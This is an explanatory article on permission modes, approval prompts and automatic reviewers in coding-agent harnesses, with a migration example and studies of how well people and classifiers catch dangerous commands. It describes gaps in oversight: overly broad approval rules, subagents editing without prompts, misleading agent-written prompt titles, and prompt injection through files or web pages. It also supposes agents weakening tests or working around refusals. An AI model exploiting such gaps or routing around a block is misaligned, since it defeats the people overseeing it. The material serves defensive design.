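The tests for the Python functions are weak evidence that a change works. When Bhat added the functions, the accompanying test switched the mode to `acceptEdits`, asked the model for 2+2, switched back and asked for 3+3. Neither question needs a tool, so the test shows that a session keeps working after a mode change, but not that the new mode alters any decision. A programmer who relies on the switch can check it with a harmless command that needs approval.

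### How long a change lasts

A Claude session keeps its new mode until something changes it again, and some clients carry the choice over to later sessions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, from September 2026, the VS Code extension can start new conversations in the mode the developer last picked, if that was Manual, Edit automatically or Auto. The desktop app saves a choice for each folder. Picking Plan affects only the current conversation or session. A developer who loosens the mode to get through the test fixes may therefore find that the next day's session starts with the same loose permissions.

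Codex attaches most changes of this kind to the start of a turn. A client can include a different model, working folder or sandbox policy in `turn/start`, and OpenAI makes these the defaults for later turns in the same session. Suppose the tests need to download a package, so the client allows network access:

```
{"id": 40, "method": "turn/start", "params": {
  "threadId": "thr_123",
  "input": [{"type": "text", "text": "Fix the failing tests."}],
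  "sandboxPolicy": {"type": "workspaceWrite", "networkAccess": true, ...}}}
{"id": 41, "method": "turn/start", "params": {
  "threadId": "thr_123",
  "input": [{"type": "text", "text": "Apply the migration."}]}}
```

The second request doesn't mention the network, but the migration can still use it and may reach the live database. To prevent that, the client has to send a stricter sandbox policy with the second request. By contrast, `outputSchema`, which fixes the format of the agent's answer, applies to only one turn.

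`turn/start` also accepts an approval policy, which determines when Codex asks for permission. OpenAI doesn't list this policy among the settings that carry over to later turns, so sending it with every turn is safer.

Lin (2026), in *feat(app-server): turn/steer API*, explains that `turn/steer` rejects these settings because Codex would not apply them to a turn already in progress. Rejecting them is better than the silent success of Claude's system prompt options, because it immediately signals to the client that nothing has changed. But a developer who wants a stricter sandbox halfway through a Codex turn has to interrupt the turn and start another.

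Changing the model can also affect the prompt. If a client resumes a Codex session with a different model from the recorded one, Codex issues a warning, and the next turn includes a one-time instruction about the switch.

### Calls that are already running or waiting

Switching Claude Code to a stricter mode doesn't affect a migration that has already started, because Claude Code checks a call before running it and a new mode covers only later requests. To stop the migration, the developer has to interrupt it. The same is true in Codex, where a running command belongs to a turn whose settings the client can't change.

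One settings change that does affect running calls is disabling the tools that an SDK application provides from its own process. When the client disables them during a session, Claude Code immediately returns an error to the model for each call to those tools that is still running. It doesn't wait for the application's code to finish, so a migration that the code started may continue after the model receives the error.

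If the developer changes mode while the classifier is reviewing the migration, Claude Code discards the verdict unless the new mode also requires classifier review for that call. After discarding a verdict, it prompts the developer for approval or, in `dontAsk`, denies the call. A late approval from the classifier therefore can't let the migration through after a switch to `default`.

The developer shouldn't expect a new mode to settle an approval request that is already open. The SDK's permission requests have no time limit, and a call stays blocked until the application answers, so the developer should refuse the request if they don't want the migration. In Codex, the client can likewise decline the request or interrupt the turn.

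Two prompts in Claude Code's terminal combine an answer with a change of mode. A prompt for a shell command can offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves this command and leaves later ones to the classifier. Approving a plan also moves the session into another mode so the agent can begin editing. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but at the plan prompt it approves the plan. A developer who wants to leave plan mode without approving the plan has to press Escape first.

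### Tightening one group of tools

If the developer switches the whole session to `default` for the migration, they may also get a prompt for every test run. The TypeScript SDK has a narrower control, `setMcpPermissionModeOverride()`, for tools from an MCP server. With it, the client could leave the session in `auto` and apply `default` rules only to the database server's tools.

Claude Code applies the override only in `auto` and `bypassPermissions` modes, so the override can't loosen the session's rules. An override on the database server also has no effect if the agent reaches the database through the shell, for example by running `./migrate.sh`.

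The programmer can mark an individual tool `always_ask` if it runs in the application's own process. A change to this policy applies from the model's next call to that server's tools. `always_ask` doesn't always lead to a prompt. In `auto` mode, the classifier can approve the call first, unless the programmer also marks the tool as destructive. In a cloud session running in `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code approves the call without using the callback, regardless of how the programmer has marked the tool.

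### What subagents inherit

According to Anthropic, a subagent inherits the main session's mode if that mode is `plan`, `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions`, even if the subagent's own definition sets a different one. In May, Anthropic's list of inherited modes did not include `plan`. Now that subagents inherit it, the main agent cannot avoid a plan review by handing the edits to a subagent.

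When the parent session is in `default` or `dontAsk` mode, a subagent instead runs in the mode its definition sets. But Claude Code never applies `bypassPermissions` from a definition, and it applies `auto` only where auto mode is available to the subagent.

Suppose the main session is in `default` mode, and someone has defined a test-fixing subagent with `acceptEdits`. The developer gets a prompt before the main agent edits a file, but the subagent can edit the same file without one. Switching the main session to `default` therefore doesn't make every edit wait for approval. For that, the developer also has to check the subagent definitions, or use an ask rule or a hook.

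Using `bypassPermissions` is risky because every subagent inherits it. Anthropic warns that subagents may have different system prompts and less constrained behaviour than the main agent. A developer who gives the main agent full access also has to trust each subagent it starts.

### When a new model changes the mode

Since version 2.1.299, Claude Code moves an `auto` session to `default` when the developer switches it to a model that auto mode doesn't support, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. It also sends the application a status message with the new mode. Calls that need approval and match no allow rule then go to the callback. If the application has no callback or other way to approve calls, Claude Code denies them, so an unattended session may no longer be able to run its tests.

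Switching back to a supported model doesn't restore auto mode. The client has to request `auto` again, and that request fails while the unsupported model is active.

Broad allow rules can make a session in `default` less strict than one in `auto`. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules such as `Bash(*)`, which approves every shell command, and it restores them when the session leaves. According to the September documentation, the auto mode classifier blocks production migrations unless something permits them. If the developer leaves auto mode with `Bash(*)` in the settings, the restored rule approves the migration at step 5, and nothing else checks it. An ask rule for the migration script prevents this, because Claude Code applies ask rules before allow rules and enforces them in both modes.

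### A mode that someone must enable at launch

A client can't switch a Claude session to `bypassPermissions`, which removes nearly all the checks, unless someone enabled that mode when the session started. Terminal users enable it with a launch flag or a setting, and TypeScript SDK programmers set `allowDangerouslySkipPermissions`. This prevents a single mistaken keystroke from removing the checks in an ordinary session. A project's own settings file can't start a session in this mode, so downloading someone else's code doesn't enable it. Administrators can block the mode altogether.

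In a terminal, making `bypassPermissions` available changes how a session behaves even if the developer never selects it. Plan mode loses its blocks, as described above, and the first option for approving a plan switches the session to `bypassPermissions`. If auto mode is also available, Shift+Tab passes through `bypassPermissions` on the way to `auto`, so a tool call made at that moment could run unchecked. It therefore seems sensible to make the mode available only in the isolated environments it is meant for.

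### Modes and session options in ACP

Under ACP, each agent defines its own modes. When a session begins, the agent can send the client a list of modes, each with an id, a name and an optional description, and identify the current one. The client can show the modes in a menu and change the mode with `session/set_mode`, whether the agent is idle or generating a response.

An editor's mode menu can show the same name for two agents that apply different rules. One agent's "plan" mode might hold every edit for approval, while another's might only change the system prompt. The developer has to check each agent's documentation to find out whether the harness enforces the mode.

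The agent can also change its own mode. A common case is a tool that the model calls when it is ready to move from planning to implementation:

1. The model calls the tool.
2. The harness usually asks the developer for permission, as it would for other tools.
3. Once the developer chooses an option, the tool changes the mode.
4. The agent sends the client a `current_mode_update` notification containing the new mode, and the client updates its display.

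The notification keeps the display correct, but it arrives after the mode has changed. The permission request lets the developer refuse the change beforehand, but ACP describes this request as usual practice rather than a requirement. A client therefore shouldn't assume that a session will stay in plan mode until the developer changes it.

Some harnesses don't report every change. In September, a developer could follow a local Claude session from a phone and see its current mode, unless that mode was `bypassPermissions`, which the session never reported. If someone at the computer switched to `bypassPermissions`, the phone kept showing the old mode.

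ACP is replacing these dedicated modes with a general mechanism, Session Config Options, and will remove the mode methods in a future version. For now, agents can offer both so that older clients keep working. A mode can bundle instructions, tools and approval rules. With separate options, an agent could let the developer tighten approvals for the migration without also changing how the model works on the tests. But the agent still defines each option, so a label such as "strict" doesn't show the editor whether the harness will hold the migration command.

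## Holding an action until someone approves it

If the session's mode and rules leave the developer to decide whether to run the migration, the harness has to show the developer the command, wait for an answer, act on it, and tell the model if the developer refuses. It may also have to remember the answer, because some answers apply to later commands too.

### Five messages for one command

For the migration, Codex and its client would exchange these messages, in the order that OpenAI documents and shortened here:

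```
{"method": "item/started", "params": {"item": {"type": "commandExecution", "id": "cmd_9",
  "command": "./migrate.sh --database staging", "cwd": "/home/dev/shop", ...}}}
{"id": 52, "method": "item/commandExecution/requestApproval", "params": {"itemId": "cmd_9", ...}}
{"id": 52, "result": {"decision": "accept"}}
{"method": "serverRequest/resolved", "params": {"threadId": "thr_123", "requestId": 52}}
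{"method": "item/completed", "params": {"item": {"id": "cmd_9", "status": "completed", ...}}}
```

Despite its name, `item/started` arrives before the command runs, so that the client can show the migration as pending. The approval request refers to this item through `itemId`. It can also include the command, its folder and a reason, but all three are optional. If the request omits the command and the client doesn't get it from the item instead, the developer could be asked to approve a command without seeing it.

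`serverRequest/resolved` means only that the request is no longer open, because someone answered it or the server cleared it. The client should close the dialog at that point and read the outcome from the status in the last message, which is `completed`, `failed` or `declined`. OpenAI added `declined` for commands in *[app-server] feat* to separate refused commands, which never started, from those that ran and failed. If the status is `failed`, the migration may have changed some rows.

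One line of shell can also trigger several approval requests. Lin, in *Commit graph* (2026), prepared Codex for a modified shell that checks each command in a line, and gave each approval its own id. With `./backup.sh && ./migrate.sh`, the developer could then approve the backup and refuse the migration. Both requests would belong to the same item, so a client that matched answers by item id alone could mix them up.

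### What each answer does

OpenAI documents five answers for a command, and the request can list which of them are available:

| Answer | The migration | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `accept` | Runs | The next command that needs approval gets its own request |
| `acceptForSession` | Runs | Identical commands run without a request for the rest of the session |
| `acceptWithExecpolicyAmendment` | Runs | Codex adds a rule that also covers later commands with the same opening words |
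| `decline` | Doesn't run | The turn continues, and the agent should try another approach |
| `cancel` | Doesn't run | The agent stops until the developer's next message |

The same answers are available for file edits, except the one that adds a rule. OpenAI's code translates `decline` and `cancel` into internal decisions called "denied" and "abort". The table's descriptions of these two refusals and of the session-wide approval are based on comments in *codex-cli-sdk*, an outside package for controlling Codex from Rust programs. That package defaults to "denied", which is sensible in case a program fails to set an answer.

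The two refusals suit different problems. If the command names the wrong database, the developer might choose `decline` so that the agent can correct it. But the model could also try another way to do the same thing, such as sending the migration's SQL file straight to the production database. The developer would see a request for that new command only if no rule or earlier answer already allowed it, so `cancel` is safer if nobody should apply the migration today.

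Codex's documented answers to approval requests have no field for an explanation, so the developer has to send one separately, for instance by steering the turn. In the Claude Agent SDK, the application sends the model a message with the refusal. Anthropic's sample text, "User rejected this action", gives no reason. A message such as "Wrong database. Use staging, and leave production alone" would be more useful.

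### How one answer becomes a standing approval

In Chen's example, when Codex needs approval to run `pnpm test` in VS Code, the developer can approve that command, approve it and every later command that starts with `pnpm test`, or refuse. The second option saves many prompts during the test fixes but is riskier for the migration.

In the terminal, allowing a command this way makes Codex write a rule to a file in the developer's home directory, `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, so that future runs can skip the prompt. Codex may propose the opening words itself, and OpenAI advises developers to review the proposal carefully. Through the App Server, the answer could look like this:

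```
{"id": 52, "result": {"decision": {
  "acceptWithExecpolicyAmendment": {"execpolicy_amendment": ["./migrate.sh"]}}}}
```

Suppose the developer has just approved `./migrate.sh --database staging`. The table compares a session-wide approval of that exact command with a rule for `./migrate.sh` alone, assuming each later command would otherwise need approval.

| Later command | Exact command, this session | Rule for `./migrate.sh` |
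|---|---|---|
| `./migrate.sh --database staging`, a second time | Runs | Runs |
| `./migrate.sh --database production` | Asks | Runs |
| `./migrate.sh --database staging --delete-old-tables` | Asks | Runs |
| `./migrate.sh --database staging`, in a new session next week | Asks | Runs |
| `./migrate.sh --database staging`, after the agent has edited the script | Runs | Runs |
| `python migrate.py --database production` | Asks | Asks |

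A longer prefix matches fewer commands, but it still allows anything after it. A rule for `./migrate.sh --database staging` also matches `./migrate.sh --database staging --database production`. Many programs use the last value when an option appears twice, so this command could run on the production database without a prompt. In OpenAI's examples, a rule for `gh pr view` matches `gh pr view --repo openai/codex` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because the second command puts an option between `pr` and `view`. A harmless change in word order can therefore bring the prompt back.

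The row about the edited script applies to both kinds of approval, because Codex compares the words of the command, not the contents of the files it runs. The same applies to `pnpm test`, because the project's `package.json` defines what that command does and a coding agent can usually edit that file. If the agent added the migration to the test script, running the approved command would start the migration.

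According to the Chinese tutorial site AI 编程官方教程中文版, which translates OpenAI's guide, a Codex rule that allows a command also lets it run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox gives no protection if the rule is too broad. When a line joins simple commands with operators such as `&&` and contains no variables, Codex splits it and checks each part against the rules, so approving `git add` doesn't approve `git add . && rm -rf /`.

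A developer who writes rules by hand can catch some mistakes with `not_match`, a list of commands that the rule must not cover. If the list contains `./migrate.sh --database production`, a rule for all `./migrate.sh` commands should fail its check when Codex loads it. The list tests the rule but doesn't forbid those commands. To withdraw a standing approval, the developer can delete the rule from the file and restart Codex, which reads the rules at startup.

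Other systems keep a less detailed record of approvals. *Interrupts*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework Strands Agents, includes a sample program that asks before deleting files and accepts "t" for "trust". The program stores that answer and from then on checks only the tool's name, so someone who answers "t" after reading two file paths has approved the deletion of any file the agent names later in that session.

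### One answer for several network requests

Codex can also hold a command's network access until someone approves it. These requests need their own dialog because the user is deciding whether to allow a destination, and OpenAI warns that the `command` field may not be a meaningful preview.

When several network requests are waiting for approval, Codex groups them by host, protocol and port. Suppose three test processes are each waiting to download a package from `packages.example.com` over HTTPS on port 443, and a fourth is waiting to connect to port 8443 on the same host. The developer gets two prompts, and accepting the one for port 443 releases all three connections on that port.

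Grouping prevents a burst of identical questions, but the developer approves the destination without seeing what each connection is for. If one of the three processes were uploading the customer table instead of downloading a package, the same approval would let it through. The two prompts may also look alike, because in the April 2026 version the request sent to the client included the host and protocol but not the port, even though Codex used the port to separate the prompts.

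Since February 2026, an answer can also become a lasting rule for a host (viyatb-oai, *Commit graph*, 2026). That is probably reasonable for a package registry, but the developer should answer each time for a host that also serves the live database.

### Three other ways to ask

The Claude Agent SDK, Claude Managed Agents and the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) hold the migration in much the same way, but they differ in the answers the person can give.

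| | Claude Agent SDK | Managed Agents | ACP version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the question arrives | The harness calls the application's `canUseTool` function | The session lists the waiting tool call when it goes idle | The harness sends `session/request_permission` |
| Possible answers | Allow, allow with changed input, or deny | Allow or deny | One of the options the harness offers, or `cancelled` |
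| Explanation with a refusal | A message to the model | An optional `deny_message` | No standard field |
| Standing approval | The answer can include new permission rules | Not in the answer | The harness remembers the choice and decides its scope |

The SDK is the only one of the three that lets the client change the command while approving it. The developer could replace `production` with `staging` and run the corrected command. The model's tool call still contains `production`, though, so a careful application would also tell the model about the change. Type definitions published by Tessl, a software company, show that the harness can suggest permission rules along with the question. They also include an optional `interrupt` field for refusals, which presumably serves the same purpose as Codex's `cancel`.

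In Managed Agents, the confirmation identifies the tool call it applies to. If a subagent made the call, the client also copies that agent's thread id into the confirmation so that it goes to the subagent rather than the main agent. According to Anthropic's *Events*, each tool call can also record how the service evaluated it: allow, ask or deny. Someone who reads the log after a bad migration can see whether the session's policy allowed the command or held it for confirmation.

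In the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), the harness decides which choices to offer the developer. Each option has an id, a label and a kind, such as `allow_once` or `reject_always`. The harness must also remember "always" answers, which might apply to a tool, a command or a directory. The client can't work out this scope from the kind, so the label should state it. To judge the choice, the developer needs a label like "Always allow `./migrate.sh` in this project" rather than just "Always allow".

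Under the protocol, the harness must not treat a response as approval if the client returns an option the harness didn't offer or an outcome it doesn't recognise. Closing the dialog counts as `cancelled`, and the migration must not run. In version 1, `cancelled` meant the whole turn was ending, but in version 2 it may mean only that the developer closed the dialog, so the agent can carry on with other work.

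### What the prompt shows and what will run

In version 1 of ACP, a permission request contained the tool call but no text of its own, so many agents put their question in the tool call's title. That title also appears in the session's timeline, so a call titled "Run migrate.sh" could become "This will rewrite 100,000 rows. Continue?" and keep that title after the migration had finished.

Following a proposal by benbrandt, version 2 keeps the prompt's title and optional description separate from the tool call. The `subject` describes what the request is about. For a command, it must contain the command and the full path of its folder, because `./migrate.sh` can be a different script in each project.

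The separation keeps the timeline accurate, but it also means that the prompt contains two accounts of the same action:

```
"title": "Apply the migration to the test database",
"subject": {"type": "command",
  "command": "./migrate.sh --database production", "cwd": "/home/dev/shop"}
```

The title comes from the agent, which may be mistaken or may be following instructions hidden in a file it has read. A developer who reads only the title would approve a change to the live database. The protocol therefore advises clients to describe the action from the subject, present the title as the agent's text, and show commands and paths in full, since cutting off a long command could hide `--database production` at the end. Software that approves requests automatically shouldn't rely on the title, the description or an option's label alone. Labels can also mislead, so agents shouldn't label an option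 "No" if its kind is `allow_once`.

These are recommendations, and they only help when the command shows what it will affect. If `./migrate.sh` reads the database name from a settings file, even a complete and accurate subject may not show the developer which database will change. A team could make the script require the name as an argument, so that every approval request includes it.

### Waiting for an answer

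Anthropic's SDK blocks a tool call until the application answers, so the application has to keep running, which is easy for a few minutes and awkward overnight. Strands Agents avoids this by stopping the agent loop and saving the question. For the migration, this would go as follows:

1. Before the tool runs, the programmer's hook calls `interrupt()` with a name for the question and a reason, such as the command and the database.
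2. The loop stops and returns the question, with an id, to the application. A session manager saves the state to storage, so the program can exit.
3. Hours later, the developer answers. The application starts a new agent object with the same session id and passes in the answer.
4. The hook runs again from the beginning. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of stopping the loop.
5. If the answer is yes, the migration runs. Otherwise the hook cancels the tool call and can give the model a message.

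Because the hook runs twice, anything it does before `interrupt()` happens twice. A hook that emailed the developer before the call would send a second email after the developer answered. The risk is greater when a tool calls `interrupt()`, which Strands Agents also allows. A migration tool that changed half the table before requesting approval for the rest could change the first half again when it reran.

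If the model requested several tools at once, the ones not held for approval still run during the wait. For example, the agent could finish editing the code to match the new table while the migration waits. If someone then refused the migration, the code would not match the database.

If nobody answers, the migration doesn't run in any of these designs. Codex leaves the turn paused, and Strands Agents leaves the question in storage. That protects the database, but a developer who leaves at 6 p.m. may return to find that the agent reached the migration at 6:05 and did nothing else all night. A client could refuse the request after an hour and ask the agent to do work that doesn't depend on the migration. The client shouldn't approve the request when time runs out, because silence is no evidence that anyone has looked at the command.

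Sometimes a request for approval never reaches the person. In the Python version of the Claude SDK, the message stream closes before the harness can call the permission function, so Anthropic tells programmers to keep the stream open with an extra hook.

The database may also have changed by the time a late answer arrives. Suppose the harness requests approval at 6 p.m., a colleague applies the same migration by hand at 8, and the developer approves the request at 9 the next morning. The approved command then runs the migration a second time, which would corrupt any prices already converted to cents.

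ACP covers part of this with a recommendation that the harness perform only the operation described in the request, and ask again if the command or the target it resolves to has changed. In the example, only the data has changed, so the harness would not ask again. A Strands Agents hook could check more thoroughly because it can send a second question after receiving the first answer. The hook would save the database's version number and a fingerprint of the script with the original question, compare both with the current values when the answer arrives, and ask again if either differs. A change could still happen between that check and the migration, but the gap would be seconds instead of hours.

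### Whether asking should be compulsory

All of this assumes that the harness asks for permission, which ACP makes optional. An agent "MAY request permission" before an operation. A GitHub proposal, separate from the one about steering, would require agents to get permission before writing a file or opening a terminal, or at least before accessing credentials and system files.

The main risk described in the proposal is untrusted content. Agents read web pages, database rows and commit messages through their tools, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of these. An agent that followed them could add the attacker's key to `.ssh/authorized_keys` without asking anyone. According to the proposal, version 0.9.0 of ACP's Python SDK had no permission check before either kind of operation and no limit on where an agent could write.

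The objection to enforcing approval in the SDK was that permission is each agent's responsibility. Agents already have their own permission settings, and many users deliberately allow a lot of actions in advance. An SDK rule would still interrupt those users for each action. A developer who has approved test runs for the whole session, for example, would reasonably object to a prompt before each one.

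jflam reported in *ACP mode should send session/request_permission for tool calls instead of auto-approving* that GitHub's Copilot CLI approved file writes and shell commands internally when an editor ran it through ACP. So the editor couldn't show its own approval dialog or apply its own policy.

Even if the request were compulsory, a person might not see it. ACP lets clients answer automatically according to the user's settings. AgentOS, Rivet's system for running agents, approves every request by default, without emitting an event, unless the programmer sets the policy to `ask`. With that default, a harness could request approval before every command and the developer would still never see the migration.

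Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol also makes a compulsory approval rule harder to enforce. In version 1, agents could ask the client to write files and run commands, so an editor could refuse without the developer's consent. Version 2 removed those methods because few clients implemented them consistently. The harness now does this work itself, so the editor no longer receives the commands and can't hold them back.

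A third participant suggested a compromise in which automated agents could keep running without prompts but would have to declare a permission decision for each high-impact operation. The client could then distinguish a migration that a policy had allowed from one that nothing had checked. This seems the most workable of the three positions, and Managed Agents already records a similar evaluation with its tool calls. A declaration wouldn't stop a bad migration, and a faulty harness could declare the wrong thing. But an editor could warn the developer when an agent declares that it checks nothing, before anyone asks that agent to change a database.

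## How people and automatic reviewers use these controls

The developer in the example can approve the migration, interrupt it, or let a second model decide whether it runs. In 2026, companies and academic groups published a good deal of evidence on how people use these options and how many dangerous actions each one catches.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

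Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newcomers check each action beforehand and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers had to change a setting to work any other way. And users who have turned off the approval prompts can no longer use them to refuse a command, so they have to press stop instead.

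Many interruptions have little to do with danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, the person already had enough help to continue alone.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and most turns are short enough to watch. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

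*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides later data from almost 18,000 sessions in over 700 public code repositories, up to September 2026. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Pushback after a turn would come too late to stop a migration that the agent had run during it.

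The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Their sample consists of developers who chose to publish their sessions, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the developer can't count on the agent to ask which database to change.

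By June 2026, many people had loosened their settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses nearly all checks, and 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with `python`.

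### What usage logs leave out

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for that. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive person would still approve 99.9%. People may also reject plans more often because a plan leaves more room for disagreement.

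A log can record a permission prompt, the answer and the time between them, but not whether the developer read the command. During a ten-second pause, they could have been reading it or finishing an email. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A developer who has approved 20 test runs may be tired of the prompts, and those approvals don't show whether they would accept a migration.

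*AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions run on GitHub's servers, nearly all by the Copilot cloud agent. Researchers can follow each developer's request, the agent's steps and the outcome, but even a dataset this large doesn't show how carefully the developer read the result. To measure that, they need experiments in which they know where the errors are.

### What people catch when they check an agent

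*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a web browser. A person can edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point and run several tasks at once. The system also asks for approval before consequential actions.

Twelve people used the system for three simultaneous tasks: ordering a pizza, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants wanted approval requests for high-risk actions such as payments, but six saw no need for one before the agent added an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted to be able to suggest an alternative instead of only answering yes or no.

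*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of the results from what appear to be the same sessions. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three of those six participants didn't notice, so they had no reason to take over the browser to correct the estimate. None of the three who noticed reached the correct answer.

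The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements, marks each as met, unknown or contradicted, and states the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people judged finished answers with the old and new displays. They were right about 35 of 48 answers with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who found an error took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the new display's green ticks may contribute to this higher confidence. A client that puts a tick beside "migration applied" could have the same effect.

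In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the developer's. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks missed, and in another two the checks failed visibly. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

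Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many developers treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct, a habit that makes defects like this one easy to miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes this as one of the shortcuts developers take when overseeing software agents.

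Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the experienced users in Anthropic's logs may have learned when to interrupt without becoming better at finding mistakes.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came directly after one with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a developer who catches the agent weakening a test may have relaxed again by the time the agent reaches the migration.

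On-screen activity was a poor measure of attention. Participants who resolved a hidden defect took nearly twice as long as those who missed it, and spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43%. Typing and cursor speed didn't distinguish the two groups. Software that measured attention by clicks and keystrokes would probably overlook people who had stopped to read.

### How many dangerous commands people approve

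Anthropic also tested approval prompts directly, paying 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The dangerous migration in the example comes at the end of the session, after the developer has answered all the prompts about tests.

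These testers may have been less careful than a developer working on their own database. The project wasn't theirs, they knew someone was evaluating them, and they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the reviewer that came out ahead. Still, the testers' catch rate was only 13.6%, so developers could do considerably better without careful reading being the norm.

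People did much better in another experiment. According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions under one of three systems: approval of each action, automatic review, or rules the participants wrote themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that when prompts showed actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, people using per-action approval accepted 40.3% of them and stopped the rest. The simulated day had only 18 actions, and overreach was common among them. People probably stay more alert when bad requests are frequent than when one appears after 50 harmless ones.

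Writing rules in advance didn't help. Participants who did so approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent to them for review, and in an analysis of the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval. The 66.8% is hard to interpret because participants saw only the actions that their own rules singled out. But the lower overall protection suggests that it is risky for a developer to write a few rules at the start and then stop paying attention.

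### What an automatic reviewer sees and decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most calls never reach the reviewing model. The harness allows read-only tools, file edits inside the project, and whatever the user's narrower rules permit. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere generally go to the classifier, which works in two stages:

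1. A fast filter answers only yes or no to whether it should block the call, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the call, the model examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier checks the call against a list of things to block, such as destroying data or sending secrets outside the company. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. The harness shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but leaves out the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The harness also leaves out tool results, because a web page or file might contain instructions from an attacker. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

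This protection can also keep the classifier from catching mistakes. Suppose the agent reads a settings file and finds that `./migrate.sh` will use the production database. The classifier receives the command but not the contents of the file, so it may be unable to detect that the target is wrong. Anthropic has since given it some more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a project has unsaved changes.

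Codex's reviewer is a separate agent that receives more context. It gets a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the action awaiting approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore notice the production address in the settings file, but the text it reads could also contain an attacker's instructions.

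The Codex reviewer handles only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly because they cross the sandbox boundary. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

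Both reviewers return the reason for a refusal to the agent, which should then look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. An agent that keeps trying eventually reaches a limit:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals in total | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens then | The harness goes back to asking the person, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask | The harness interrupts the turn |

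A Codex user can overrule a reviewer's refusal with the `/approve` command, but this covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 calls

A reviewer's miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful calls it allows, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless calls it blocks. If an agent makes *N* calls and a share *h* of them is harmful, the reviewer allows *N* × *h* × *m* harmful calls and blocks *N* × (1 − *h*) × *f* harmless ones.

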